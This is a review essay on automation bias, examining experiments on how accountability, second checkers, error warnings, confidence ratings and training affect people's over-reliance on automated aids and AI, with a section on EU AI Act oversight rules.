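The students' result is a reason to think that imposed accountability can work, and the pilots' result is only weak evidence against it. The experiments differed in their participants, tasks, sample sizes and what people had to justify. The pilots expected to explain their performance and strategies in general, which is closest to the condition in which students were accountable for overall performance. That condition reduced errors, so the difference in instructions does not obviously explain why the results differed.

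Prior accountability seems a better explanation. A student who takes part for course credit has little reason to care about a gauge, so the prospect of an interview can make a large difference, whereas an airline pilot already has most of the motivation an interview could supply. If this is right, accountability should help most in jobs where nobody normally looks at the operator's work, and least in aviation, where it was first tried against automation bias. The pilots' high error rate would then also suggest that motivation is only part of the problem, since they already had strong professional reasons to check.

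### Accuracy, speed, outcome and process

Being accountable for speed could even encourage commission errors, since checking a gauge before following the aid takes time. Similarly, someone who must justify their tracking has a good reason to keep their eyes on the moving circle. Employers can easily create the same conflict by asking staff to check an automated system carefully while measuring how many cases they finish per hour.

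An employer can ask how a person reached a decision (the process) as well as whether it was accurate (the outcome). Asking about the process matters because an operator who never checks a good aid will usually get good outcomes. A supervisor who reviewed five randomly chosen events from the 100 in Skitka's earlier study would have a 52 percent chance of seeing none of the AMA's twelve failures. If the supervisor judged only outcomes, a student who had obeyed every message without checking the gauges would then appear faultless. A record of where the student had looked would reveal the lack of checking on almost any event.

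Rare failures also make it more expensive to motivate people through outcomes. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong, *c* the cost to the operator of checking and *L* the penalty for missing a failure. If checking always catches a failure, it is worth the operator's trouble when

*pL* > *c*, or *L* > *c*/*p*.

The penalty has to be more than about eight times the burden of a check if the machine fails on 12 percent of events, and more than 100 times if it fails on 1 percent. These figures rise to about 83 and 1,000 if only a tenth of missed failures are discovered. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* likewise argues that motivating people to monitor AI costs more as its errors become less frequent. It also warns that requiring a human in the loop without reconsidering pay and accountability can create an illusion of control.

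Process accountability avoids some of this difficulty, because an employer can reward people for checking the machine even when it turns out to be right. But people can perform the checks without thinking about what they see. Most of the students who accepted the first false diagnosis in the space-capsule experiment had opened every necessary reading, so they would have passed a review based on their clicks.

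No form of accountability helps someone who has no real opportunity to check the automation. Cummings describes the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Its displays were confusing and often wrong, and its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

### Later experiments, including those with AI

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on accountability, the task and the interface. But few experiments have varied accountability. Wilkins found only two published studies of it in human-automation systems, the 2000 student experiment and Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017).

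Shah and Bliss gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat task in which they had to tell friend from enemy, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. They held some of the students accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. Accountable students may have stopped following the less reliable aid's bad advice, or they may have ignored both aids, including the better one's useful advice. Distinguishing these explanations requires counting errors separately for good and bad advice. The estimates are also rough, because each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13 students if the groups were equal.

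According to Wilkins, the researcher was present as an authority figure in both studies, so participants may have been responding to that person. Wilkins therefore ran a simulation game with 40 participants and no such figure. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared with an automated partner and in both partners' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The pilots' result was roughly the reverse, since the feeling mattered but the interview did not. Wilkins' evidence is weak, however. He tested eleven measures, and the three that differed are probably not independent, since sharing resources can affect both scores. The question about preparedness may also have measured confidence more than accountability.

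Experiments with AI have more often varied pay than accountability. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), people received AI advice as a second opinion, and the researchers put them under pressure by presenting a performance bonus as something they could lose. The pressure improved their decisions. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people solved mazes with an AI's help and over-relied on it less often when a correct solution earned them a bonus. Participants in these experiments did not have to justify their decisions to anyone. The results support the broader idea that over-reliance depends partly on motivation, and they make it harder to conclude that accountability has any effect that money does not.

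Accountability could also increase reliance on automation. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy discuss the worry that officials will follow an algorithm because they fear punishment for departing from it. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice and the defendant reoffends, the judge may have to explain that choice, while a judge who followed bad advice can blame the algorithm. The effect of accountability then depends on whether people expect to answer for all their mistakes or only for those they make against the algorithm's advice.

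Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered an experiment that comes closer to testing diffusion of responsibility. About 400 people will forecast product demand, most of them with an AI tool. The researchers will tell some participants that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others that an outside analytics team monitors and corrects it. They will separately vary what participants hear about the tool's development and reliability. A further experiment of the same size will separate liability for blame, performance monitoring, and the right to challenge the AI's output, which ordinary accountability tends to combine.

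Their main measure is the weight people give to the advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast)/(AI forecast − initial forecast).

If someone first forecasts sales of 100, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its answer. With about 80 people in each group, the experiment should detect a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. A higher weight among people who can leave errors to the analytics team would show that shared responsibility increases reliance. The researchers are also measuring the accuracy of the final forecasts, which is needed to tell whether shared responsibility increases *over*-reliance.

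## Adding a second checker: two-person crews and a robot inspector

Long before anyone wrote about automation bias, airlines, hospitals and power plants guarded against missed problems, usually by having two people check the same thing. If one person misses an event with a probability of 0.3, two people who work equally well and independently will both miss it with a probability of only 0.09. But people who share a job tend to put in less effort. In 1989, Harkins and Szymanski found that groups of three watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

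Experiments that add a second checker test the responsibility account more directly than the first simulator study's questionnaire, because the experimenter decides who shares the job.

### Pairs of students in the flight simulator

Skitka describes a crew experiment with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. They used the same simulator and the same kind of aid as before. They completed four trials instead of eight, with six opportunities for each kind of error. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot also watched for events while working through up to 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

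The average across all conditions was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. About half made at least one omission error, and almost 80 percent obeyed two or more false instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either type of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors* and concluded that teams and individuals were equally likely to err.

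An average of 1.85 omissions is 31 percent of the six unannounced events. If two students each missed that share independently, both would miss the same event only 9.5 percent of the time, for an average of about 0.6 omissions. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large, but it could easily have missed a gain of half an error. A second person may therefore have helped a little, but far less than independent checking should.

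Loafing could explain this, but so could the multiplication. A pilot in a pair had the same tasks as a student working alone. If the pilot watched the gauges as usual and the co-pilot was too busy multiplying to look at them much, the pair would do about as well as one person, even if neither loafed. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, point out that the experiment did not directly measure how much anyone monitored, which makes it hard to say whether the students loafed.

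### What training changed

The students also received one of three kinds of training. The first group heard that they *could* check the AMA's instructions against the gauges and the map, and the second group heard that they *must* do so. The third group heard that they must, and also learned what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to prevent them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the AMA.

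The prompt made no significant difference, perhaps because students soon came to read a word that appeared with every message as part of the message. Training reduced commission errors. Students averaged 3.84 of these errors after the normal training, 3.31 after hearing that they must verify, and 2.59 after learning about the errors. Even the last group followed 43 percent of the false instructions.

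Skitka reports that the group trained about errors did significantly better than both other groups, and that the order to verify had no effect. The data only partly support the first claim. If each kind of training had 32 crews, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between normal instructions (an average of 3.84 errors) and training about errors (2.59) runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 errors, so the training almost certainly beat the normal instructions. The interval for the difference between the order to verify (3.31) and training about errors runs from about −0.2 to 1.7, which includes zero. The three averages would also fit a simpler explanation, that the order to verify helps somewhat and explaining the errors helps somewhat more.

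None of the training reduced omission errors. When the AMA gives a false instruction, a student who has learned to doubt its messages knows at that moment which gauge to check. When the AMA misses an event, it sends no message, so the student can catch the event only by constantly scanning the gauges and the map. Most of that scanning happens while nothing is going on, and knowing about omission errors does not make it less tedious.

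The training did not change who was responsible, since all the students were told that their job was to respond correctly. Yet it reduced commission errors, which suggests that some students had obeyed the AMA because they did not realise how it could mislead them, rather than because they felt it was responsible for the outcome. However, students can also infer from a lesson on over-reliance what the experimenters are watching for, so the training may have worked partly by making them feel accountable.

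### Professional crews

Mosier and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, put two-person crews of professional airline pilots through simulated flights and found that automation bias persisted. The pilots did no better with a colleague than alone. Neither training about the bias nor a prompt to verify had any effect. Their performance on flights with automation failures depended mostly on how well they had done on a control flight and on how important the event was.

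Skitka notes that this study had no group of pilots flying alone. The comparison with solo pilots therefore relies on earlier experiments and cannot show how much the second pilot contributed. Still, adding a second professional did not remove the problem. The false engine fire also produced the same "phantom memory" of nonexistent warning signs as in the earlier experiment with single pilots. Two pilots who see the same displays, discuss a fire and shut down the engine together may confirm each other's false memory instead of correcting it.

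### Counting checks instead of errors

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey directly measured how much people checked an automated system. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored automation that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings. Some participants worked alone, while others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count. The automation never failed, so the experiment could not measure how many failures people caught.

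Participants working alone fully checked an average of 112.28 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 84.56, about a quarter fewer. Together, the two partners covered 125, not significantly more than one person working alone. If each had checked as many as a solo participant, independently of the other, they would have covered about 137.

Participants also rated their agreement that they were solely responsible for monitoring, on a scale from 1 to 4. The median was 4 for those working alone and 1.5 for those with a partner, which mostly confirms that they had understood the instructions. Those who knew they shared the job checked much less, but their reported motivation and feelings of liability did not differ significantly from those of people working alone. With 36 people and a four-point scale, however, only a large difference was likely to show.

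Cymek and colleagues also cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies safety in nuclear organisations. If loafing lowers each person's reliability by about 15 percent for every person added, a crew of two or three is still more reliable than a single operator, but a larger crew eventually becomes less reliable.

Cymek followed this up in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), again comparing people who monitored automation alone and in pairs. Participants who expected only the team to be evaluated checked less and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Those who expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs of them did better than a single person. Like the experiment that held students accountable for accuracy, this one changed what people expected to happen afterwards, and their monitoring improved. It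 is better evidence about the cause, because having a partner had removed the prospect that someone would notice one's own lapses, and the feedback restored it.

### One checker after another

In the chemical plant, both partners monitored the system at the same time. Nurses who double-check a dose usually work one after the other, as do a person and an automated aid when the aid answers first. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments on such sequential checks that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022. Participants checked the quality of chemical products, either alone or as the first or second person in a team, while doing two other tasks.

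Second checkers who saw the ratings of a highly reliable first checker verified far fewer products than people working alone, and they missed more defects. They did not put the saved effort into their other tasks, for which they alone were responsible. First checkers did not reduce their effort, whether or not the second checker saw their ratings. Second checkers who did not see the ratings did not reduce theirs either. In both experiments, the two people together still found more defects than one person alone.

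This suggests that people slacken when they can see that a colleague has already done the job well, not simply because they have a colleague. Similarly, in a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In a study of materials testing, telling people that the first inspector was highly experienced did not change how many flaws they found, probably because they could see that this inspector missed a third of them. However, the pairs in the 2016 experiment checked less even though they could not see each other's results, so people can slacken without seeing a colleague's good work.

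In Cymek's own experiments, participants had no other tasks. They searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which was rare and partly hidden by noise. When second checkers could not see the first person's marks, they searched for as long as people working alone and found as many targets. Pairs found 71 percent of the targets, while individuals found 40 percent.

In the second experiment, second checkers saw marks supposedly made by their partner. The marks were always correct for the first three quarters of the session, then stopped, although nine targets remained. Second checkers did not loaf compared with people working alone. They found an average of 3.05 of the nine targets, and people working alone found 3.21, a negligible difference. Second checkers searched each image for less time than first checkers did (7.02 seconds against 8.89), but not significantly less than people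 working alone (7.62). They also raised fewer false alarms than people working alone.

Cymek suggests that the lighter workload may explain why the large effect found in 2022 did not reappear. That would fit the earlier finding that people over-rely on automation mainly when they also have manual tasks. It would also suggest that loafing is not simply a loss of motivation, because people with no other tasks have just as much reason to leave the work to a colleague.

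### A robot that inspects first

All these partners were human, or supposedly human. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first checker with an industrial robot arm called Panda. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of the board the student had uncovered and for how long.

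One group received boards that the robot had apparently inspected already, with red marks around the defects, and had to find any it had missed. The other group worked alone while the robot inspected different boards nearby. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had prepared its marks. Each student saw 320 images in four blocks over about 90 minutes, with 24 defects in each block. The robot marked every defect correctly in the first three blocks but missed five in the fourth.

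Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of these five defects, and students working with the robot found 3.30. The reported *p*-value is 0.029, but the test statistic shows that it comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but the evidence that students found fewer defects with the robot is modest. Results also varied much more among students with the robot. Some of them may have missed most of the five defects while others searched as well as the students working alone.

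The measures of effort showed no such difference. Students working alone and those working with the robot both uncovered around 90 percent of each board, and both spent about 19 seconds on each image in the first block and 11 seconds in the last two. However, the statistical comparisons of area and time left out the fourth block, so they tested students' effort only before the robot's misses.

Afterwards, the students rated four statements on a seven-point scale. Both groups strongly agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search, and both agreed with "I felt responsible for the task". None of the ratings differed significantly between the groups (all *p* > 0.14).

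An earlier experiment with a robot had produced nearly the reverse pattern. In *Social Loafing with Robots*, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, working either separately from a partner or towards a shared total. The number of bags and mistakes did not depend on whether the partner was a robot or a person, or on whether they shared the total. But people reported the least effort when they shared the task with the robot, even though they thought it performed worse than the human partner, which should have made them feel more needed. In the later study, people said they tried as hard but did worse. More recent experiments with AI have not settled the matter. *Idle Minds* (2025) reports that the effect of AI on loafing varied with how strongly people perceived its presence and with their confidence in their own knowledge.

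### Missing more without trying less

In the circuit-board study, the students who worked with the robot missed more defects. If diffusion of responsibility were the cause, they should have felt less responsible and tried less hard, but there is no sign that they did either.

Those steps may have happened without the measures detecting them. With about 20 students in each group, a test is likely to detect a difference in ratings only if it is large. Students in a laboratory may be reluctant to admit feeling less than fully responsible. Nearly everyone agreed with the statements about effort and responsibility, which leaves little room for one group to score higher. The statement about responsibility also referred to the whole task. A student might feel responsible for delivering well-inspected boards but still see finding most of the defects as the robot's job.

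Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch favour a different explanation, which they call "looking but not seeing". In their view, students kept moving the square over the boards at the usual speed but thought less about what it revealed. Some of the students in Manzey's space-capsule task had similarly opened the right readings without taking them in. A drop in mental effort would not show up in the area searched or the search time, and people might not notice it themselves. The researchers suggest measuring mental effort by recording brain activity.

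If that is what happened, it could still be social loafing, since the definition requires reduced effort but not awareness of it. But if people can lose motivation without noticing, asking them how responsible they felt is a poor way to detect it, and the correlation between off-loaded responsibility and errors in the first simulator study becomes less informative. The circuit-board results suggest that people can miss what a machine misses without feeling any less responsible.

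People may also shift less responsibility onto a machine than onto another person. In the first study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in the processing of bank loans. They rated their own responsibility at 47.81 out of 100 if they had worked with an AI, compared with 40.81 if they had worked with another person. The difference is small, and the study didn't compare working with an AI to working alone. Even the higher rating is less than half of the scale, so people may still feel less responsible beside an AI than they would alone. But the result is a reason not to assume that people loaf as much with machines as they do with each other.

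### How marks can guide attention

The robot's marks could have made students miss defects even if they were trying as hard as ever, because a red square on a blurred board attracts the eye. Suppose a student spends 11 seconds on a board and uses three of them to confirm a marked defect. That leaves eight seconds for the rest of the board, while a student without marks can divide all 11 as they like. Both spend the same time and may uncover the same area, but the student with marks examines the unmarked parts less closely.

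The marks also changed what the students learned from the first three blocks. Those who worked alone found about 80 percent of the defects, or nearly 60, in these blocks. Those who worked with the robot saw 240 boards on which every defect was already marked, so they never found one that the robot had missed. Cymek notes that, in studies of baggage and cancer screening, people often overlook things they seldom find. By the fourth block, the robot's partners had had no practice at finding unmarked defects and had good reason to expect none outside the red squares, even if they still felt fully responsible for the boards.

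The mammogram experiment is evidence against this explanation, because its second checkers also saw only correct marks for three quarters of the session and then did about as well as people working alone. That task was much harder, though. People working alone found only about a third of the last nine targets, so the second checkers had less room to do worse. Seeing correct marks also cannot explain why the pairs in the chemical plant checked less, since they saw none of their partners' work.

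To separate the effects of attention and responsibility, an experiment would have to vary the marks and the division of responsibility independently. All the inspectors could work after the same robot, but only half would see its marks. Within each half, the researchers would tell some inspectors that they alone were responsible for missed defects, and others that they shared responsibility with the team that runs the robot. If the marks guide attention away from unmarked defects, inspectors who see them should miss more defects even when solely responsible. If shared responsibility is the cause, those who share it should miss more even when they see no marks.

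## Warning recruiters about system errors or about their responsibility

If people over-rely on a machine because they expect it to be right, a warning that it makes mistakes should lead them to check it more. If they over-rely on it because they feel less responsible, they may need a reminder that the decision is theirs. Cordula Kupfer and her colleagues at the University of Graz tried both in their 2023 hiring experiment, *Check the box!*

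### Choosing applicants with a faulty dashboard

The 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, imagined working in human resources. They had to fill two jobs, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to choose and rank five of ten applicants. A dashboard that supposedly used AI rated how well each applicant suited the job.

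The first screen listed all ten applicants with their ratings. Half the participants saw one overall percentage for each applicant and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality, but this difference did not significantly affect their choices. Clicking on an applicant opened a page about their background, from which participants could open detail pages and the transcript of an interview with a chatbot. The researchers planted three errors in each task that participants could not discover from the first screen. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

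All participants read a description of the dashboard, and 28 read nothing else. Another 33 also read how the AI compared applications with the job requirements, and that similar systems had been found to make errors. The remaining 32 read that they were responsible for the decision under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

Both of the longer texts also told participants to verify the dashboard's assessment. If either group checked more than the neutral group, the instruction, rather than the reason given for it, could explain the difference. The error warning was also more specific, since it told participants to check all the relevant information before deciding, which comes close to asking them to open more pages.

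### More checking, but no better choices

The table gives the average results for each group.

| | Neutral text | Error warning | Responsibility text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first task | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detail pages opened, second task | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
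| Own rating of their decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

In the first task, participants who had read the error warning opened significantly more detail pages than the neutral group. In the second task, this difference was almost as large but not significant, though the warned participants used the chatbot transcripts significantly more, spending 32 seconds on them compared with 15 in the neutral group. The responsibility text had no significant effect on checking.

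The evidence that the warning worked is weaker than this may sound. Kupfer and colleagues recorded time, clicks and pages visited for three kinds of page in two tasks, 18 measures in all. Only four differed significantly between the warned and neutral groups, and three of them concern the same transcripts in the second task. Still, the warned group had the higher average on 16 of the 18 measures, which suggests a real but modest effect.

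Both exceptions concern the time spent on the main applicant pages. In the first task, the warned group reportedly spent 121 seconds there and the neutral group 234. This may be a misprint, because a gap that large would normally be significant in a sample of this size, and the article reports no significant difference in time for that task. If the figure is right, the warned participants partly replaced one kind of checking with another.

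Neither text significantly changed how many suitable applicants people chose. Every group averaged more than four out of five, so there was little room for improvement. If the dashboard's top five included both overrated applicants, a participant who copied it would have chosen only three suitable ones. So most people in the neutral group probably corrected some of its errors without any warning. The researchers also excluded four people who worked unusually fast in both tasks. This is a common precaution against careless answers, but in a study of over-reliance it may remove some of the people who relied on the dashboard most.

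Participants who opened more detail pages made better choices, with a correlation of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. The warning led to more checking but no detectable improvement in choices, though only a small improvement should be expected. In the first task, the warning raised the number of detail pages opened by 0.67 standard deviations. If opening these pages directly improves choices, the expected gain is 0.67 × 0.49, or about 0.33 standard deviations, which is roughly a quarter of an applicant. The actual difference was 0.29 of an applicant, close to this prediction but too small for the experiment to detect reliably. In the second task there was no gain.

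The warned participants also rated their own decisions significantly higher than the neutral group rated theirs, although their choices were not significantly better. The higher ratings may partly be accurate reports of how much the warned participants had checked, rather than false confidence, because two of the four statements on the rating scale were about whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked.

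### Why the responsibility text may have failed

After the tasks, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible for the decision under the GDPR. The average was 3.50 for those who had read the responsibility text, 2.70 for those who had read the error warning and 2.64 for the neutral group. The researchers took this as a sign that the text had made people feel more responsible.

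However, the statement combines checking, feeling responsible and the GDPR as the reason. The neutral text did not mention the GDPR, so someone in that group could feel fully responsible and still disagree. The responsibility text may have done little more than give people a legal reason for something they already felt. The item used to test the error warning had a similar flaw, because it combined checking the dashboard with knowing that errors might occur as the reason. The warned group averaged 4.03 on this item and the other two groups 3.00.

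Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of an effect. One is that people perform better when they are responsible for how they reach a decision, but not when they are responsible only for the outcome. This fits the sentence that made participants responsible for the selection, but it fits less well with the announcement that they would have to explain their reasoning, which is about the process.

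The other explanation is that participants in any experiment expect someone to evaluate them, so they may all have felt responsible already. A question about the GDPR would not have measured this. The explanation is plausible, but students in the earlier flight simulations also knew they were in an experiment, and those who had to justify their accuracy still made fewer errors. The hiring participants may have needed a stronger announcement than a sentence or two at the end of a printed text.

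The sample may also have been too small. With about 30 people per group, a comparison of two groups has only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the size the researchers planned for. In the first task, the responsibility group opened 2.15 more detail pages than the neutral group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −3.90 to 8.20. This interval includes the 6.86-page increase that the researchers found for the warning.

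The experiment also does not establish that warning people about errors works better than telling them they are responsible. The warned group opened 4.71 more detail pages than the responsibility group in the first task, but the published averages and standard deviations imply an interval for this difference from about −0.6 to 10.0. One text had a significant effect and the other did not, but the difference between them is not significant. The result is at most a hint that people check more when they know how a system can fail, as in the flight simulator, where training about the two errors reduced commission errors.

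A general warning also leaves people to work out what kind of error to look for. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) had 260 people choose applicants online with the help of either an ethnically biased hiring algorithm or an unbiased one. When asked directly, about 60 percent of those with the biased algorithm had not noticed the bias. But the group with the biased algorithm changed more scores than the other group did, so some of them may have corrected individual scores without seeing the pattern. People with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were less likely to notice the bias. A reminder to be careful may do little to help recruiters if the biased scores look right to them.

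Kupfer and colleagues suggest that employers could deliberately insert errors into such systems and point them out to anyone who misses them. The space-capsule task provides some support for this, since people who had seen the aid fail rarely accepted its later false diagnosis.

### Showing how confident the aid is

A single warning before the task does not show people *which* recommendations to doubt. An aid could instead display a confidence rating for each one. This is a form of transparency, which means giving users information about what an automated system is doing and why.

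Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested confidence ratings with 56 psychology students who steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. An aid recommended turning left or right. The students knew it was imperfect, and it was wrong in eight of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. Half the students also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage.

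Students who saw these ratings followed 60.6 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3 percent for students who did not see them. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.27), and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 percentage points lower with the ratings to 26 points higher. The ratings are unlikely to have reduced over-reliance much, and may have had no effect or even increased it. They also had no significant effect on how often students followed correct advice or how much they trusted the aid.

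The confidence ratings were useful, but they made the differences in the aid's accuracy look much smaller than they were. The aid displayed 65 to 69 percent confidence in the hardest scenarios, where it was wrong 41 percent of the time, and 75 to 80 percent in the easiest, where it was never wrong. Even in the hardest scenarios it was right more often than not, so a student who could not judge the situation independently still had reason to follow it. A low rating would help only students who responded by looking harder at the ships and could then see the better turn.

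An explanation before the task seemed more promising. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the aid took into account the rules for passing other ships. These students followed 68 percent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 85 percent in an earlier study without this explanation. They also followed somewhat more of its correct ones. But the researchers had also changed the aid's algorithm and compared separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement.

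### EU rules on automation bias

The European Union's AI Act includes awareness of automation bias in its rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to supply these systems in a way that helps the people overseeing them remember that they may follow the output automatically or trust it too much. They must also be able to understand the system's limitations and override it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

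The duty to explain a system's limitations resembles the error warning in the hiring experiment. Making people aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system is closer to the training about omission and commission errors in the flight simulator study, which did not reduce omissions. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the Act also requires at least two people to verify each match separately. Separate verification is sensible because second checkers in the product-inspection experiments made less effort when they could see a reliable colleague's ratings.

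Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, not to reduce it. They argue that the Act demands effective measures, but warn that providers may treat this as a duty to notify people. The duty also falls on providers, while the organisation using the system controls workload and many other causes of over-reliance. Enforcement would be difficult too, because one can rarely prove from a single bad decision that automation bias caused it.

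Awareness of automation bias may not even be enough to make a decision human under the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Laux and Ruschemeier read a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice to mean that a decision can fall under this restriction if it depends decisively on an automated result, even when a person has the power to decide otherwise. A recruiter who knows about the bias but always follows the ranking could therefore still be making automated decisions.

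As of December 2026, the AI Act's oversight requirements do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk. These uses include recruitment, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) gives candidate ranking tools as a typical example. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards to help companies comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies have published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

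Many existing systems may stay outside the rules for longer. A ranking tool already on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

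## Difficulty, effort and attention in prescribing and reading medical images

Warnings and reminders of responsibility can help only people who have attention to spare. A nurse may accept that checking an alarm system is her job and still miss its failures because she is busy with a patient. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

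On this account, attention can fail because a person looks at the instruments too rarely, or looks at the right one without taking in what it shows, as some students in the space-capsule experiments seem to have done. Either can happen without the person feeling less responsible or thinking the machine infallible, although someone who thinks an aid is reliable has more reason to attend to something else.

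### One task or several

The best-known evidence for competition between tasks is a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. People in a simulated flight had to steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine instruments. They over-relied on the automation, but people who had only the instruments to watch did not. This suggests that neither high trust nor a weaker sense of responsibility is enough to cause over-reliance. Trust may still matter when a person has to choose where to look.

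In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence and found automation bias even when people had only one task, although many researchers had concluded that it occurs only when people have several at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and they had high verification complexity, meaning that it was hard to work out whether the automation was right. To check a prescription, for example, a doctor has to compare each medicine with the patient's illnesses, allergies and other medicines, whereas a gauge can be checked at a glance. Answers that are hard to check could do similar harm to extra tasks, because both use up attention. The evidence for this is patchy, since few of the studies tested statistically whether people with automation did worse than a comparison group without it.

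### Prescribing with good and bad alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on a single task that is hard to check. 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree each read nine short patient histories. For each patient, they had to enter a list of medicines into a simulated prescribing system, leaving out the one that was dangerous for that patient. They could look up any medicine in a standard drug reference built into the system.

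In three of the nine scenarios, the system had no alerts. In another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. A student who prescribed the dangerous medicine made an omission error, and one who withheld the safe medicine made a commission error. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference.

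The researchers also varied the task's complexity. Six lists had three medicines, and three lists had eight medicines and more medical details to compare. In three of the short-list scenarios, the system interrupted students while they were reading the drug reference and made them calculate a dose before they could continue. The table gives the percentage of students who made each error.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
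|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors, short list | 45.8 | 7.5 | 79.2 |
| Omission errors, short list with interruption | 54.8 | 8.2 | 79.3 |
| Omission errors, long list | 48.3 | 9.2 | 75.0 |
| Commission errors, short list | 3.3 | 4.2 | 69.2 |
| Commission errors, short list with interruption | 6.0 | 1.0 | 59.5 |
| Commission errors, long list | 12.5 | 10.0 | 64.2 |

Correct alerts reduced omission errors by about 40 percentage points, and incorrect ones raised them by 33.3 points for short lists, 24.5 for interrupted ones and 26.7 for long ones. Without alerts, the students missed about half of the dangerous medicines, whereas unaided students in the flight simulator missed almost nothing. So most of the omissions with incorrect alerts would probably have happened anyway.

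The article's abstract gives the commission errors as 65.8, 53.5 and 51.7 percent, but these are percentage-point increases over the scenarios without alerts. The actual rates are the higher ones in the table. Overall, students followed 64.3 percent of the false alerts, almost exactly the rate at which students in the flight simulator obeyed false instructions. The medical students didn't have to handle a joystick or meet a deadline, so people can make commission errors without competing tasks. But some of the students may have withheld the medicine because that seemed safer than prescribing a drug that might do harm.

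The false alert may also have contributed to the omissions. Each list contained exactly one dangerous medicine, and a student who had just removed a medicine because of an alert could easily have felt that the problem was solved. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the missing warning, because the two always occurred together.

### Why longer lists made no difference

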